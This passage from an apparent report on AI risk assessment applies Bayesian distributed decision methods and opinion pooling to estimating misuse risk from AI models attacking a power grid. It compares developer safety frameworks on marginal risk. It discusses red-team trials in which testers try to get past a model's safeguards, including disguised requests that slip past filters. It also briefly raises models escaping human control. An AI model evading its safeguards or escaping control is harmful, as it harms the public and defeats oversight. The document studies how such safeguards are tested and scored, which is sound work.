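The theorem also has a converse. If the likelihood fails to separate over a range of parameter values that the teams consider possible, the system is no longer sound or distributed. The parameters have become dependent, so the teams' separate distributions no longer determine the joint one. In a 2018 version of the theorem, Leonelli and colleagues put both directions together: a system that starts out sound and distributed stays so if and only if its rules admit only separable data. (The theorem assumes that beliefs are spread over a continuous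 range of values. The grid example uses two values for each parameter, but the multiplication works in the same way.)

The converse means that careful statistics within each team are not enough. The group must also either agree on a rule about which data to admit or share data and calculate jointly. A simpler measure of loss wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the coordinator only had to add the means of a and b, the capability team would need the safeguards team's distribution to calculate its own mean after the twenty failures.

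Barons and colleagues' model of the UK food system lets parameters change over time, but each panel's parameters drift separately from the others', so the panels can still update independently each year. A developer that tightened its safeguards whenever its AI model became more capable would break this separation, because changes in b would then depend on a.

### When the structure itself is wrong

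Data can also separate perfectly and still give a bad score. Smith and colleagues give an example with a random sample of 100 units, and Leonelli prints the full table in his thesis. In the food setting, the units are items of food:

| | Controls adequate | Controls inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not contaminated | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Contaminated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each panel sees only its own totals. Both find an even split and report a mean of 0.5, and the coordinator multiplies these to get 0.25. But only 5 of the 100 items were both contaminated and poorly controlled. Smith and colleagues write that someone who saw the whole table would put the figure at about 0.05.

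That conclusion needs one more step. The example assumes that contamination and poor controls are independent events once their rates are known. Under this assumption, the likelihood of the table is

θ₁⁵⁰ × (1 − θ₁)⁵⁰ × θ₂⁵⁰ × (1 − θ₂)⁵⁰

This separates, so even someone who saw the whole table would get 0.25. They would get 0.05 only if they dropped the independence assumption. They would have good reason to drop it, because if the events were independent, about 25 items would be both contaminated and poorly controlled, and a count as low as 5 would be practically impossible. Leonelli notes that the data appear to conflict with the assumption.

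Neither panel could therefore have found this mistake in the shared structure from its own totals. As before, the second panel can fix it by reporting the conditional rate, here 5 out of 50, or 0.1. The coordinator multiplies this by 0.5 to get 0.05, and the full data separate again. But the second panel can find that rate only if it knows which items were contaminated, just as the safeguards team has to know in which of its trials the model was capable.

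### Rules for admitting evidence

Smith and colleagues compare their rules for admitting evidence to those of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical treatments and sets strict standards for which studies to include. A group may exclude or delay evidence because its relevance is unclear, it would take too long to analyse, or the group couldn't defend it in public. Smith and colleagues imagine an unpublished study suggesting that forecasts of cancers after Chernobyl were far too high. The responsible panel might find the study convincing but still have to leave it out until other scientists had accepted it. The score can therefore differ from what the team members privately believe.

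For the grid, the rules might sort test results like this:

| Evidence | What it depends on | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the safeguards off | a | Capability team |
| Attempts to get past the safeguards on tasks the model can certainly do | b | Safeguards team |
| End-to-end trials with a record of both stages | a and b, in separate factors | Each team uses its own stage |
| End-to-end trials with only a final result | a × b | Neither team; the coordinator keeps it as a check or calculates jointly |

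The coordinator must decide whether to admit a type of test before seeing its results. Admitting only the successes, because they separate into a factor for a and a factor for b while failures don't, would inflate the estimate of a × b. If one of the twenty trials had succeeded, the correct average of a × b would be 0.043, but a coordinator who admitted the success and ignored the nineteen failures would get 0.135.

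Leonelli shows that, for data sets collected independently of one another, the largest collection that keeps the system sound and distributed is unique and consists of every data set whose own likelihood separates. The coordinator can therefore judge each type of test separately, and the order in which the results arrive doesn't matter.

The group also needs a log with one entry for each piece of evidence, showing where it came from, which parameters it bears on and which team has used it. Otherwise, a team can easily count the same result twice. Suppose the safeguards hold in one trial on a task the model can certainly do. This lowers the safeguards team's mean from 0.20 to 0.172. If the same trial also appears in an outside evaluator's report and the team mistakes it for a second trial, the mean falls to 0.146. Evidence that all the teams have read needs an entry too. For example, if a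 published incident report bears only on a, the log should assign it to the capability team.

### Designing tests that separate

The outside group could have avoided most of the difficulty by recording whether the model was capable in each trial. Without that record, an end-to-end failure is a case of missing data. Barons and colleagues warn that missing data and unobserved common causes almost always prevent the likelihood from separating.

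Suppose the testers repeat each of the twenty attacks with the safeguards off and find that the model can do five of them, all of which the safeguards had stopped. The capability team uses five successes out of twenty and gets a mean of 0.227. The safeguards team uses no bypasses out of five and gets 0.089. The product is 0.020, about the same as before, but now the coordinator can correctly multiply the two means, and the teams can keep updating separately. Repeating the attacks this way requires access to a version of the model without safeguards, which an outside tester may not have.

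A record can omit later variables in a Bayesian network and the likelihood will still separate, as long as the record includes every variable that comes before the ones it contains. For example, a record of whether the model was capable is usable even if nobody attempted a bypass. But if a failed bypass could mean that the model was incapable, it isn't enough to record only whether the tester got through.

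A team can also design an experiment that informs only its own parameters, usually by fixing the variables that point to the one it is studying. For example, the safeguards team could put a harmless stand-in task behind the same filters, using a task that the model always completes when nothing blocks it. If the tester fails, the safeguards must have stopped the attempt. Smith and colleagues prove that evidence from independent, randomised experiments of this kind separates by team when the network is causal, meaning that setting a variable to a value affects later variables just as if it had taken that value naturally.

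This causal assumption can be the weak point. Leonelli gives the example of a laboratory that exposes food to controlled doses of radiation. A panel that uses the results after a nuclear accident assumes that crops in the field absorb radiation in the same way. Similarly, the safeguards team would assume that the filters respond to the stand-in task as they would to a real attack. This assumption could easily be false if the filters check for particular words or tools.

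### When to check and when to recalculate

Smith and colleagues suggest using evidence that the rules exclude from the score as a check on it. The coordinator can calculate how likely the result was under the teams' current beliefs. In the grid example, the chance of no successes in twenty trials was about 50%, so the failures are no reason to doubt the shared structure. Six or more successes had a chance of only about 3%, so after a result like that, the teams should look for a missing arrow, a common cause or a badly defined variable before changing any numbers.

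But a result can pass this check and still change which option is best. At the original cost of $12 million, the stricter safeguards are the better choice before the trials, at $118 million against $124 million for the present ones. After twenty failures, the joint calculation gives $116.5 million for the stricter safeguards and $108.0 million for the present ones, so the present ones become the better choice. A coordinator who used the trials only as a check would see nothing unusual and would still recommend the stricter safeguards.

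A better rule is to recalculate jointly whenever the result could change the decision. The coordinator can identify those results before the trials begin. On these figures, the present safeguards are better by $8.5 million after no successes and by about $0.5 million after one. After two or more, the stricter safeguards remain the better choice. The group can therefore agree in advance to recalculate jointly after zero or one success.

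The joint calculation doesn't have to end the teams' separate work. Each team can go on updating with its own evidence and leave the end-to-end trials out. The coordinator then applies the trials as an extra factor at the end:

average of a × b after the trials = E[a × b × (1 − a × b)²⁰] ÷ E[(1 − a × b)²⁰]

The averages on the right use only the teams' separate beliefs, which are still independent. When a team revises its distribution, the coordinator repeats this last step. This method follows from Bayes' rule and gives the correct 0.020, but the coordinator needs each team's full distribution, or at least its first 21 moments, instead of one mean. Also, no single team can explain the final figure any more, and having a team that could was one of Smith and colleagues' reasons for wanting a distributed system.

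### What strict rules cost

Smith and colleagues call a score based only on admissible evidence conservative, meaning that the group can defend it, not that it errs on the side of safety. If the group leaves out the twenty failed trials, the model appears to add $24 million to the expected loss instead of the correct $8 million. Even the coordinator who wrongly multiplied the updated means got closer, with $11.3 million. If three of the twenty trials had succeeded, the correct figure would be about $62 million, and leaving the trials out would understate the added loss by more than half.

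This is a bigger drawback for AI than for the problems the method was built for. Nobody can stage a nuclear accident to see how the whole system behaves, but a developer can have skilled testers attack the complete safeguarded model. Such trials are often the most realistic evidence available, and they can reveal interactions that separate tests miss. For example, a disguised request might get past the filters but confuse the model so much that its help is useless.

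There is still a case for excluding some of these trials. A few failed trials reveal little about rare successes, and a result that nobody can trace to a cause is hard to defend or learn from. But for the grid, excluding the trials loses so much that it should be the last resort. The best solution is to record both stages where testers have the access, and the next best is a joint calculation.

### Approximations

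Leonelli's thesis suggests two remedies for data that don't separate. The group can admit only the part that does, or it can accept a system that is only approximately distributed. To judge the effect of leaving data out, he proposes comparing each option's expected utility with and without the missing data. For the present safeguards after twenty failures, the difference is $16 million. Someone has to do the full calculation to find out whether it was necessary, so this measure would be more useful for testing a rule on past or simulated cases than for deciding each new one.

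For the approximate approach, Smith and colleagues point to variational Bayes, a family of methods that replace a complicated joint distribution with a simpler one close to it. In 2015 they wrote that preliminary results with similar methods were promising, provided the group kept checking whether the shared structure fitted the data. They said details would follow. In 2020, Barons and colleagues still listed approximations as something to devise and gave no method.

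In the grid example, a standard variational calculation looks for independent distributions for a and b that together come as close as possible to the true joint distribution. The teams take turns revising their distributions, each using the log-likelihood averaged over the other team's latest beliefs, until the figures stop changing. The means settle at about 0.21 for a and 0.11 for b, and their product is 0.023. That is closer to the correct 0.020 than the 0.028 from multiplying the updated means.

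However, the approximation treats the parameters as independent from then on. If the capability team later established that a was 0.5, the coordinator would calculate 0.055 instead of the correct 0.030. The teams would do better to keep the original trial results and repeat the calculation whenever a team learns something important.

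## When two teams judge the same variable

Outside assessors often test the same abilities as a developer's own staff, so two teams may reasonably judge the same variable. Suppose the developer's capability team puts the probability that the model can carry out the attack (A) at 0.1, while an outside assessor puts it at 0.5. The other figures are as before, with the stricter safeguards at their original cost of $12 million.

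| Probability of A | Expected loss with present safeguards | Expected loss with stricter safeguards, including running cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (developer) | $108 million | $114 million | Present |
| 0.5 (assessor) | $140 million | $122 million | Stricter |

The better choice changes when the probability of A passes 0.20. The coordinator can make one team responsible for the variable, average the two judgements, or treat both as evidence and form its own judgement.

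Letting one team own the variable while the other only passes on its evidence doesn't help when both teams have seen the same results and disagree about what they mean. The two groups in the malware pilot disagreed in this way. The assessor may also doubt that a developer eager to release its model will judge the results fairly.

Before averaging, the group should decide whether the average is meant to represent its members fairly or to make the best use of their evidence, a distinction Dietrich and List (2014) draw in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. A committee might want fair representation, but a risk score needs to make the best use of the evidence.

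### Averaging probabilities or odds

An opinion pool is a formula that merges several probability judgements into one. The linear opinion pool is a weighted average:

pooled p = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, 0.1 and 0.5 give 0.30.

The logarithmic opinion pool instead multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal weights, A gets √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 and "not A" gets √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671. Dividing 0.224 by their sum gives a pooled probability of 0.25 for A. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The developer's odds are 1 to 9 and the assessor's are 1 to 1, so the pooled odds are 1 to 3.

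Linear and logarithmic pools barely differ for moderate judgements. On the hardest puzzle in the malware pilot, one group's average was 72% and the other's was 38%. A linear pool gives 55% and a logarithmic pool gives 56%. Weighting the five experts equally, instead of the two groups, gives 58%, so the choice of weights matters more here than the choice of formula.

The pools differ much more when one team is nearly certain. If the developer had said 0.001 instead of 0.1, the linear pool would give 0.25 and the logarithmic pool 0.03. If one team says 0, the logarithmic pool gives 0, whatever the other team thinks. This makes the logarithmic pool risky for a group that worries about overconfidence. However, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites two studies in which it performed very well on real data.

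### Pooling before or after a calculation

A coordinator would like to get the same answer whether it pools the judgements before or after calculating. Each formula meets one version of this requirement but fails another.

The first version involves marginalising, or adding up the probabilities of detailed outcomes to get the probability of a broader one. Suppose the teams assign probabilities to three outcomes: the model is incapable, it is capable but the safeguards hold, or it is capable and a user gets past them.

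| | Incapable | Capable, safeguards hold | Capable, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Assessor | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The teams' probabilities for A are still 0.1 and 0.5. The linear pool gives A a probability of 0.30 whether the coordinator pools the three outcomes and then adds the last two, or adds first and then pools. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 if the coordinator adds first but 0.19 if it pools first. The second figure is lower because the logarithmic pool takes probability away from outcomes on which the teams disagree, so their sharp disagreement about the safeguards also lowers the pooled probability that the model is capable.

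The second version concerns updating on shared evidence. Suppose both teams see a new test result that is nine times as likely if A holds as if it doesn't. The developer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the assessor's from 0.5 to 0.9. Pooling the new figures logarithmically gives 0.75, the same as updating the old logarithmic pool of 0.25. Pooling them linearly gives 0.70, but updating the old linear pool of 0.30 gives 0.79.

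Statisticians call a pool externally Bayesian if the group gets the same answer whether it pools its opinions before or after updating on a new result. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, note that members of such a group don't have to meet again after each new result, and that nobody can gain influence by insisting that the group pool its opinions before a result comes in. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for combining prior distributions from several sources, prefers the logarithmic pool partly for this property.

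### Why no formula does everything

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the early work on such properties. Much of it asks which formulas satisfy a given list of requirements. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, restate the main results, which apply when there are more than two possible outcomes:

- Only linear pools survive marginalising and also preserve unanimity, meaning that they return the experts' own probabilities when the experts agree on everything.
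- Only logarithmic pools are externally Bayesian and also preserve unanimity. (In Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, the proof relies on some technical conditions.)
- No pool can survive marginalising, be externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity unless it always copies one expert.

For each variable, the ownership rule copies the beliefs of one expert. This counts as a defect, called "dictatorship", in the theorems, but an owner's beliefs satisfy every property on the list because they belong to one coherent reasoner. The impossibility results are therefore a reason to keep one owner per variable where the group can. A group that wants two teams' judgements on the same variable has to decide which property to give up.

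Some authors question whether the properties are worth having. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues against marginalising, using the example of someone who asks two professors for several probabilities, including the probability that Richard Nixon was an extraterrestrial, and plans to ignore any professor who thinks this possible. A linear pool with fixed weights can't do that, because its figure for each event depends only on the professors' figures for that event. Similarly, an assessor's strange answer about the safeguards might be a good reason to trust its answer about A less.

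According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, objected more generally that a pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief and so doesn't have to behave like one. That objection is less helpful to the coordinator in the grid example, who wants the score that a single consistent reasoner would compute.

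### What pooling does to a network

The problem gets worse when two teams judge several of the same variables. Suppose the developer and the assessor both judge whether the model is capable and whether the safeguards would fail against a determined user of a capable model. Both teams treat these two events as independent. The developer gives each event a probability of 0.1, and the assessor gives each 0.5.

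The coordinator could pool the teams' probabilities for each event separately, get 0.30 for each, and multiply them to get a 0.09 probability that both happen. It could instead pool the teams' whole networks. The developer's probability that both events happen is 0.01 and the assessor's is 0.25, so the linear pool is 0.13. At $400 million for each bypass, the model adds $36 million to the expected loss under the first method and $52 million under the second.

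The events are dependent in the pooled network, although both teams said they were independent. A linear pool with equal weights gives the same probabilities as someone who thinks one of the two teams is right about everything but doesn't know which. If that person learned that the model was capable, their probability that the assessor was right would rise from 0.50 to 0.83, and their probability that the safeguards would fail would rise from 0.30 to 0.43. Uncertainty about which team is right links the events, just as the hidden ability linked the capability and safeguards parameters earlier.

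The coordinator can therefore choose between the figures based on why the teams disagree. If the assessor is more pessimistic about both events for the same reason, such as a belief that all the developer's tests are too easy, 0.13 is the better figure. If the teams disagree about the two events for unrelated reasons, 0.09 is better, because a team that is right about one event is not much more likely to be right about the other.

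The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 for each event and 0.0625 for both, so it preserves independence here. But Pennock and Wellman show that it fails when two independent causes share an effect and the experts disagree about that effect more under some combinations of causes than others. The pool makes those combinations less likely, which makes the causes dependent. They also prove that no pool can preserve every agreed independence between individual events if it also preserves unanimity, never copies a single expert, and makes the relative probability of two outcomes depend only on the experts' figures for those two.

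Pooling each table separately has a different flaw, which is that the result depends on which way the network's arrows point. Pennock and Wellman illustrate this with two experts and two linked events. Expert 1 gives the first event a probability of 0.2, and gives the second 0.4 if the first happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. Expert 2's figures are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging the tables gives a probability of 0.300 that both events happen. If both experts reverse the arrow and rewrite their tables to match, without changing their beliefs, averaging gives 0.333. Pennock and Wellman prove that no formula avoids this dependence while preserving unanimity and never copying a single expert.

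### Pooling each table on an agreed network

Faria and Smith accept that the combined result depends on the arrows. In their method, the group first agrees on the network, including the order of the variables, and then combines each table with a logarithmic pool. Agreed independences survive because the group builds the combined probabilities from the agreed network. The impossibility theorems don't apply because they assume that the result depends only on each expert's overall probabilities and not on how the group arranged them.

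The weights can also differ from one table to another. For example, the developer could get three-quarters of the weight for the model's ability, and the assessor three-quarters for the safeguards. If the developer gives both events a probability of 0.1 and the assessor gives both 0.5, the pooled probabilities are 0.16 for the ability event and 0.37 for the safeguards event. An ordinary linear pool can't vary the weights between events, because the pooled probabilities may no longer add up correctly. Faria and Smith also allow a weight to depend on earlier variables, so the assessor could get more weight when the model is capable.

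The method keeps a limited form of external Bayesianity, which requires two conditions. First, the evidence must split into a separate factor for each variable given the variables that point to it, much like the separable data that let teams update alone. Second, any two variables that point to the same third variable must also be joined by an arrow. The grid network meets the second condition because A and B both point to H, and A also points to B.

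The group then has to update in a fixed order, starting with the last variable. Suppose it learns something about H. The developer and the assessor may disagree about how well H distinguishes a capable model from an incapable one, so they might use different likelihoods if each updated its own view of A. The group therefore pools its tables for H first, uses the result to calculate one agreed likelihood, and passes that back to B and then A. Faria and Smith prove that, under these conditions, pooling before the evidence and pooling after it give the same result.

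### When the teams disagree about the arrows

The method assumes that everyone accepts the same network. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, consider experts who don't, such as advisers to an aid agency who disagree about what causes famine. They propose that the group settle the network's arrows first and then pool the probability tables.

Voting on each arrow separately can produce a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. Suppose one expert thinks poor crops cause famine and famine causes political conflict. A second thinks famine causes conflict and conflict causes poor crops. A third thinks conflict causes poor crops and poor crops cause famine. Each arrow gets two votes out of three, but together the three arrows form a loop. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, no voting rule can simultaneously accept every possible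 set of loop-free opinions, always avoid loops, decide each arrow only by the votes on it without favouring yes or no, and avoid copying one expert.

The easiest way to avoid loops is to agree on the order of events. If the variables have a known order in time and arrows can only point forward, voting cannot create a loop, however few votes an arrow needs. In the grid example, the model's ability comes before a bypass, and a bypass comes before a blackout. The coordinator can therefore include every arrow that either team wants, which fits the earlier advice to keep a disputed arrow at first.

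Without an agreed order, the group could require a large majority for each arrow. With three variables, an arrow would need more than two-thirds of the votes, so with two teams it would need both. This rule can discard a conclusion everyone shares. Suppose both teams think identity checks reduce blackouts, but one thinks they deter attackers and the other thinks they help the police catch them. Neither route gets two votes, so the network would show the checks having no effect.

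Other options include letting one trusted expert draw the arrows, and voting on them one at a time while rejecting any that would complete a loop. With voting, the order of the votes can affect the resulting network, and Bradley and colleagues warn that whoever sets the order could use it to get the network they want.

Once the network is settled, a team may have to fill in a probability table for an arrow it rejects. Suppose an expert thinks drought causes both poor harvests and political conflict, but that harvests have no effect on conflict. Asked how likely conflict is after a poor harvest, the expert could give a high figure, because a poor harvest suggests a drought. Or the expert could imagine someone destroying the crops in a year of normal rain and give the usual figure. Bradley and colleagues call these the evidential and causal readings, and add a third in which the expert assumes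 that the agreed network is right. The coordinator has to say which reading the teams should use. For an arrow from the developer's choice of safeguards, the causal reading is the natural one, because the developer sets that variable.

### Counting the same tests twice

Even when the teams agree, the right combined probability depends on the tests behind their reports. Suppose the developer and the assessor both started with a probability of 0.2 for A and both now report 0.5. Any pooling rule that preserves unanimity gives 0.5, whatever those tests were.

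Each team's odds have gone from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1, so each team's evidence multiplied its odds by four. If both teams relied on the same tests, there is only one set of evidence and 0.5 is correct. If they ran different tests, whose results are independent once we know whether A holds, the coordinator should count both:

combined odds = developer's odds × assessor's odds ÷ starting odds

This gives 1 × 1 ÷ ¼, or 4 to 1. In an intermediate case, shared tests double the odds and each team's private tests double them again.

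| Tests behind the reports | Combined odds | Probability of A | What the model adds to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | $40 million |
| Some shared, some private | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | $53 million |
| All separate | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | $64 million |

A coordinator would count the same evidence twice by using the last row when the tests were all shared, and would lose half the evidence by averaging reports based on separate tests. Dietrich and List likewise say that geometric averaging, which is the logarithmic pool, suits opinions based on shared information, and that multiplying suits opinions based on private information.

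Both teams report 0.5 in all three rows, so the coordinator also needs to know each team's starting probability and which tests it used. The evidence log described earlier would list the tests. If both teams used the same test, the coordinator can divide out its effect once.

### Treating the judgements as evidence

Often the teams can't list everything they share. They may have read the same papers, hired people with the same training, or used the same language model to grade their results. The coordinator can then treat each judgement itself as evidence, like a reading from an instrument that is sometimes wrong. Statisticians call a coordinator who does this a supra-Bayesian.

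Suppose the coordinator's own starting probability for A is 0.2. From past experience, it expects the developer's team to report a figure as low as 0.1 for 60% of incapable models and 30% of capable ones. It expects the assessor to report a figure as high as 0.5 for 60% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones. The developer's report therefore halves the odds of A, and the assessor's triples them. If the teams' errors are unrelated, the odds become ¼ × ½ × 3 = 3/8, a probability of about 0.27.

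This approach follows directly from Bayes' rule, but it is demanding for the coordinator. If the teams' errors are related, the coordinator can't multiply the two effects and must instead judge how often each pair of reports would occur. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes Bayesian pooling as natural but difficult to apply, and computationally intractable in full generality.

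It becomes manageable if the errors follow a normal distribution, the case worked out in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. Suppose the developer's threat team estimates that 40 hostile groups have the skill to attack the grid, with a standard deviation of 10, and a government agency estimates 60, with a standard deviation of 20. The coordinator has no strong view of its own. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and r is the correlation between the two errors, the best weight for the threat team is

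w₁ = (s₂² − r × s₁ × s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

and the agency gets the rest.

| Correlation between errors | Weight on threat team | Weight on agency | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 44 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 40 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 33 | 8.9 |

If the two teams' errors are unrelated, the agency's estimate raises the combined estimate and makes it more precise. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the agency's estimate adds nothing to the threat team's. At 0.8, the combined estimate is lower than either team's, because the agency tends to make the same errors as the threat team, but larger, so its higher figure suggests that both are too high.

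The combined estimate thus depends heavily on the correlation, which the coordinator will rarely know. A negative weight is especially hard to justify when the correlation is a guess. As with the link between a and b, the coordinator can try several plausible correlations. It should assume the second team adds little precision unless there is evidence that its errors differ from the first team's.

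### Equal weights or earned ones

The pools also need weights. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues gave equal weight to every expert they kept. The main alternative is Roger Cooke's "classical model", which weights experts by their performance on calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Experts gain weight if the truth falls within their stated ranges about as often as they said it would, and if those ranges are narrow. The organisers then use the weights in a linear pool.

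Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights, which is an easy test. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were more statistically accurate on the new questions. A group that mainly fears overconfidence might therefore still prefer equal weights.

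Clemen and Winkler (1999) conclude in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* that no single process for combining experts' judgments is best in all circumstances. For AI evaluators, good calibration questions could come from tests that neither team has seen. For example, each team could predict how the model will do on held-back exercises. The teams would need to answer enough of these questions to separate skill from luck, and a team that does well on them might still misjudge a real attack.

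The group may not need exact weights, though. The stricter safeguards are the better choice whenever the pooled probability of A is above 0.20. If the assessor's judgement is 0.5 and the other is 0.1, the pooled probability passes 0.20 when the assessor's weight is above 0.25 in a linear pool or about 0.37 in a logarithmic one. A group that would give the assessor at least 40% of the weight can therefore choose the stricter safeguards without agreeing on a formula.

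## Adding up risk across several developers' models

So far, every team has been assessing the same model. A government worried about its grid faces the combined risk from all the models attackers could use. The theory covers this larger problem only if someone first builds a network that contains all the models. Without that network, the theory doesn't justify treating each developer's published score for its own model as a summary and adding the scores up. Smith and colleagues didn't build such a network for AI developers, so what follows is an extension based on arithmetic and the developers' published policies.

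### Variables that no developer owns

When several teams assess one model, the threat team provides the estimates about attackers. When several developers each assess their own model, each has its own threat team, but there is only one population of attackers and one grid. Murray and colleagues calculate misuse risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. A developer's tests mainly inform the chance of success, which also depends partly on the grid's defences. If one developer assumes 40 hostile groups and another assumes 60, the sum of their scores is not based on a single set of beliefs.

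Adding whole scores also counts some of the risk twice. Suppose two developers have models like the one in the grid example, each with a score of 0.0124. Both scores include the 0.01 chance that attackers cause a blackout without any model, so each model adds only 0.0024. The sum of the scores, 0.0248, counts the 0.01 twice.

### Why the additions don't simply add up

Suppose the same attackers would use either model. As before, the chance of a blackout is 0.05 if they get a model's help and 0.01 if they don't. Help from a second model doesn't raise the chance further. Each model provides help with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The probability that at least one does is 0.12 minus the probability that both do.

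If the two models would always help in the same circumstances, the probability that at least one helps is 0.06, and together they add 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024 to the yearly risk. If they would never both help, the probability is 0.12 and they add 0.0048. The added risk can be anywhere between these figures, so the expected loss from the two models is between $24 million and $48 million. Neither developer's report shows where in that range it falls.

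Attackers who combine models could push total risk above the range. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models with different strengths may be more harmful together than either is alone. If two models could complete an attack only together, each developer would truthfully report that its model adds no risk on its own.

How risk adds up across models depends on the kind of harm. Williams and colleagues note that harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who use a risky model, so a second such model increases the total. They also consider a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the escapes were independent, two such models would have a 1.99% chance of at least one escape, close to the 2% sum. But escaped models might also make each other more dangerous. The International Network of AI Safety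 Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) asks assessors to consider adoption at scale and interaction with other deployed systems.

### Two models with the same unknown chance

Developers who use similar data and methods may produce models with similar abilities. Suppose both models have the same unknown chance, a, of being able to carry out the attack, and a is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If we knew a, learning that one model could carry out the attack would not change our estimate for the other.

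The probability that both models have the ability is the average of a², which is half of 0.01 plus half of 0.25, or 0.13. A coordinator who had only the two means would multiply 0.30 by 0.30 and get 0.09. The probability that at least one has it is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.47, but the coordinator would get 0.51.

| How the models are related | Both capable | At least one capable |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chances | 0.09 | 0.51 |
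| Same unknown chance | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Always both capable or both incapable | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The coordinator also needs the second moment, which it can calculate from a developer's mean and variance. With three models, it needs the third moment as well. The chance that at least one of the three is capable is then 0.57, compared with 0.66 if their chances were unrelated.

A second moment is enough only if the two chances are the same. If they are only similar, the coordinator needs the average of a₁ × a₂, where a₁ is the first developer's chance and a₂ is the second's. With the same means and variances as before, this average is 0.09 + correlation × 0.04, so it could be anything from 0.05 to 0.13. Neither developer can find the correlation by testing its own model. Panel independence would make the correlation zero, but the developers would need a reason to believe that the panels are independent.

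Ignoring a positive link between two models overstates the chance that at least one is capable and understates the chance that both are. The second error matters to a government deciding whether to ask one developer to withdraw its model. If that model turns out to be capable, the chance that the other could replace it is 0.13 ÷ 0.30, or 43%, but ignoring the link would put it at 30%.

### Attackers who choose the weakest safeguards

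Now suppose that either both models are capable or neither is, with a 0.30 chance that both are. Attackers try only the model with weaker safeguards, and are equally likely to choose either if the safeguards are equally strong. A determined user gets past the present safeguards with probability 0.20 and past stricter ones with probability 0.05.

| First developer's safeguards | Second developer's safeguards | Risk added through first model | Risk added through second model | Total added |
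|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| Stricter | Present | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Stricter | Stricter | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |

When only the first developer tightens its safeguards, the risk through the second model doubles, even though the second developer has changed nothing. The network therefore needs to link the two developers' models. The clearest way is to add a variable for which model attackers choose, with arrows to it from both developers' safeguards.

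Suppose the stricter safeguards cost each developer $5 million. A developer that adopts them alone spends the money without reducing the expected loss. If both adopt them, they spend $10 million and reduce the expected loss by $18 million. Scores that left out the arrow would wrongly show each developer reducing the risk by itself.

The arrow also affects how developers learn from their data. If the first developer blocks fewer hostile accounts this year, attackers may have given up or moved to the second model. The count depends on both developers' safeguards, so neither developer can ignore the other when updating from its own counts.

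Williams and colleagues call it "questionable" that real attackers would know which model is riskiest, since attackers might just use the best-known one. The researchers think switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted model to one that attackers must run themselves could be hard.

In the example, suppose half the attackers will use only the first model and half only the second. If the first developer has the stricter safeguards and the second has the current ones, the two models add 0.0015 to the risk. If the first developer relaxes its safeguards to match the second's, they add 0.0024, an increase of 60%. An analyst who assumed that attackers switch freely between models would have predicted no increase.

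### How developers' policies treat other developers' models

Some developers' policies allow them to relax their safeguards on similar reasoning. The usual term is "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

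Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July) says that from society's point of view "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, although from October 2024 they let it relax its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The current version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

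The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively lower risks given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic must still acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument is a major factor in that decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

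The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists "the baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors its safety advisers consider. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, but only if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

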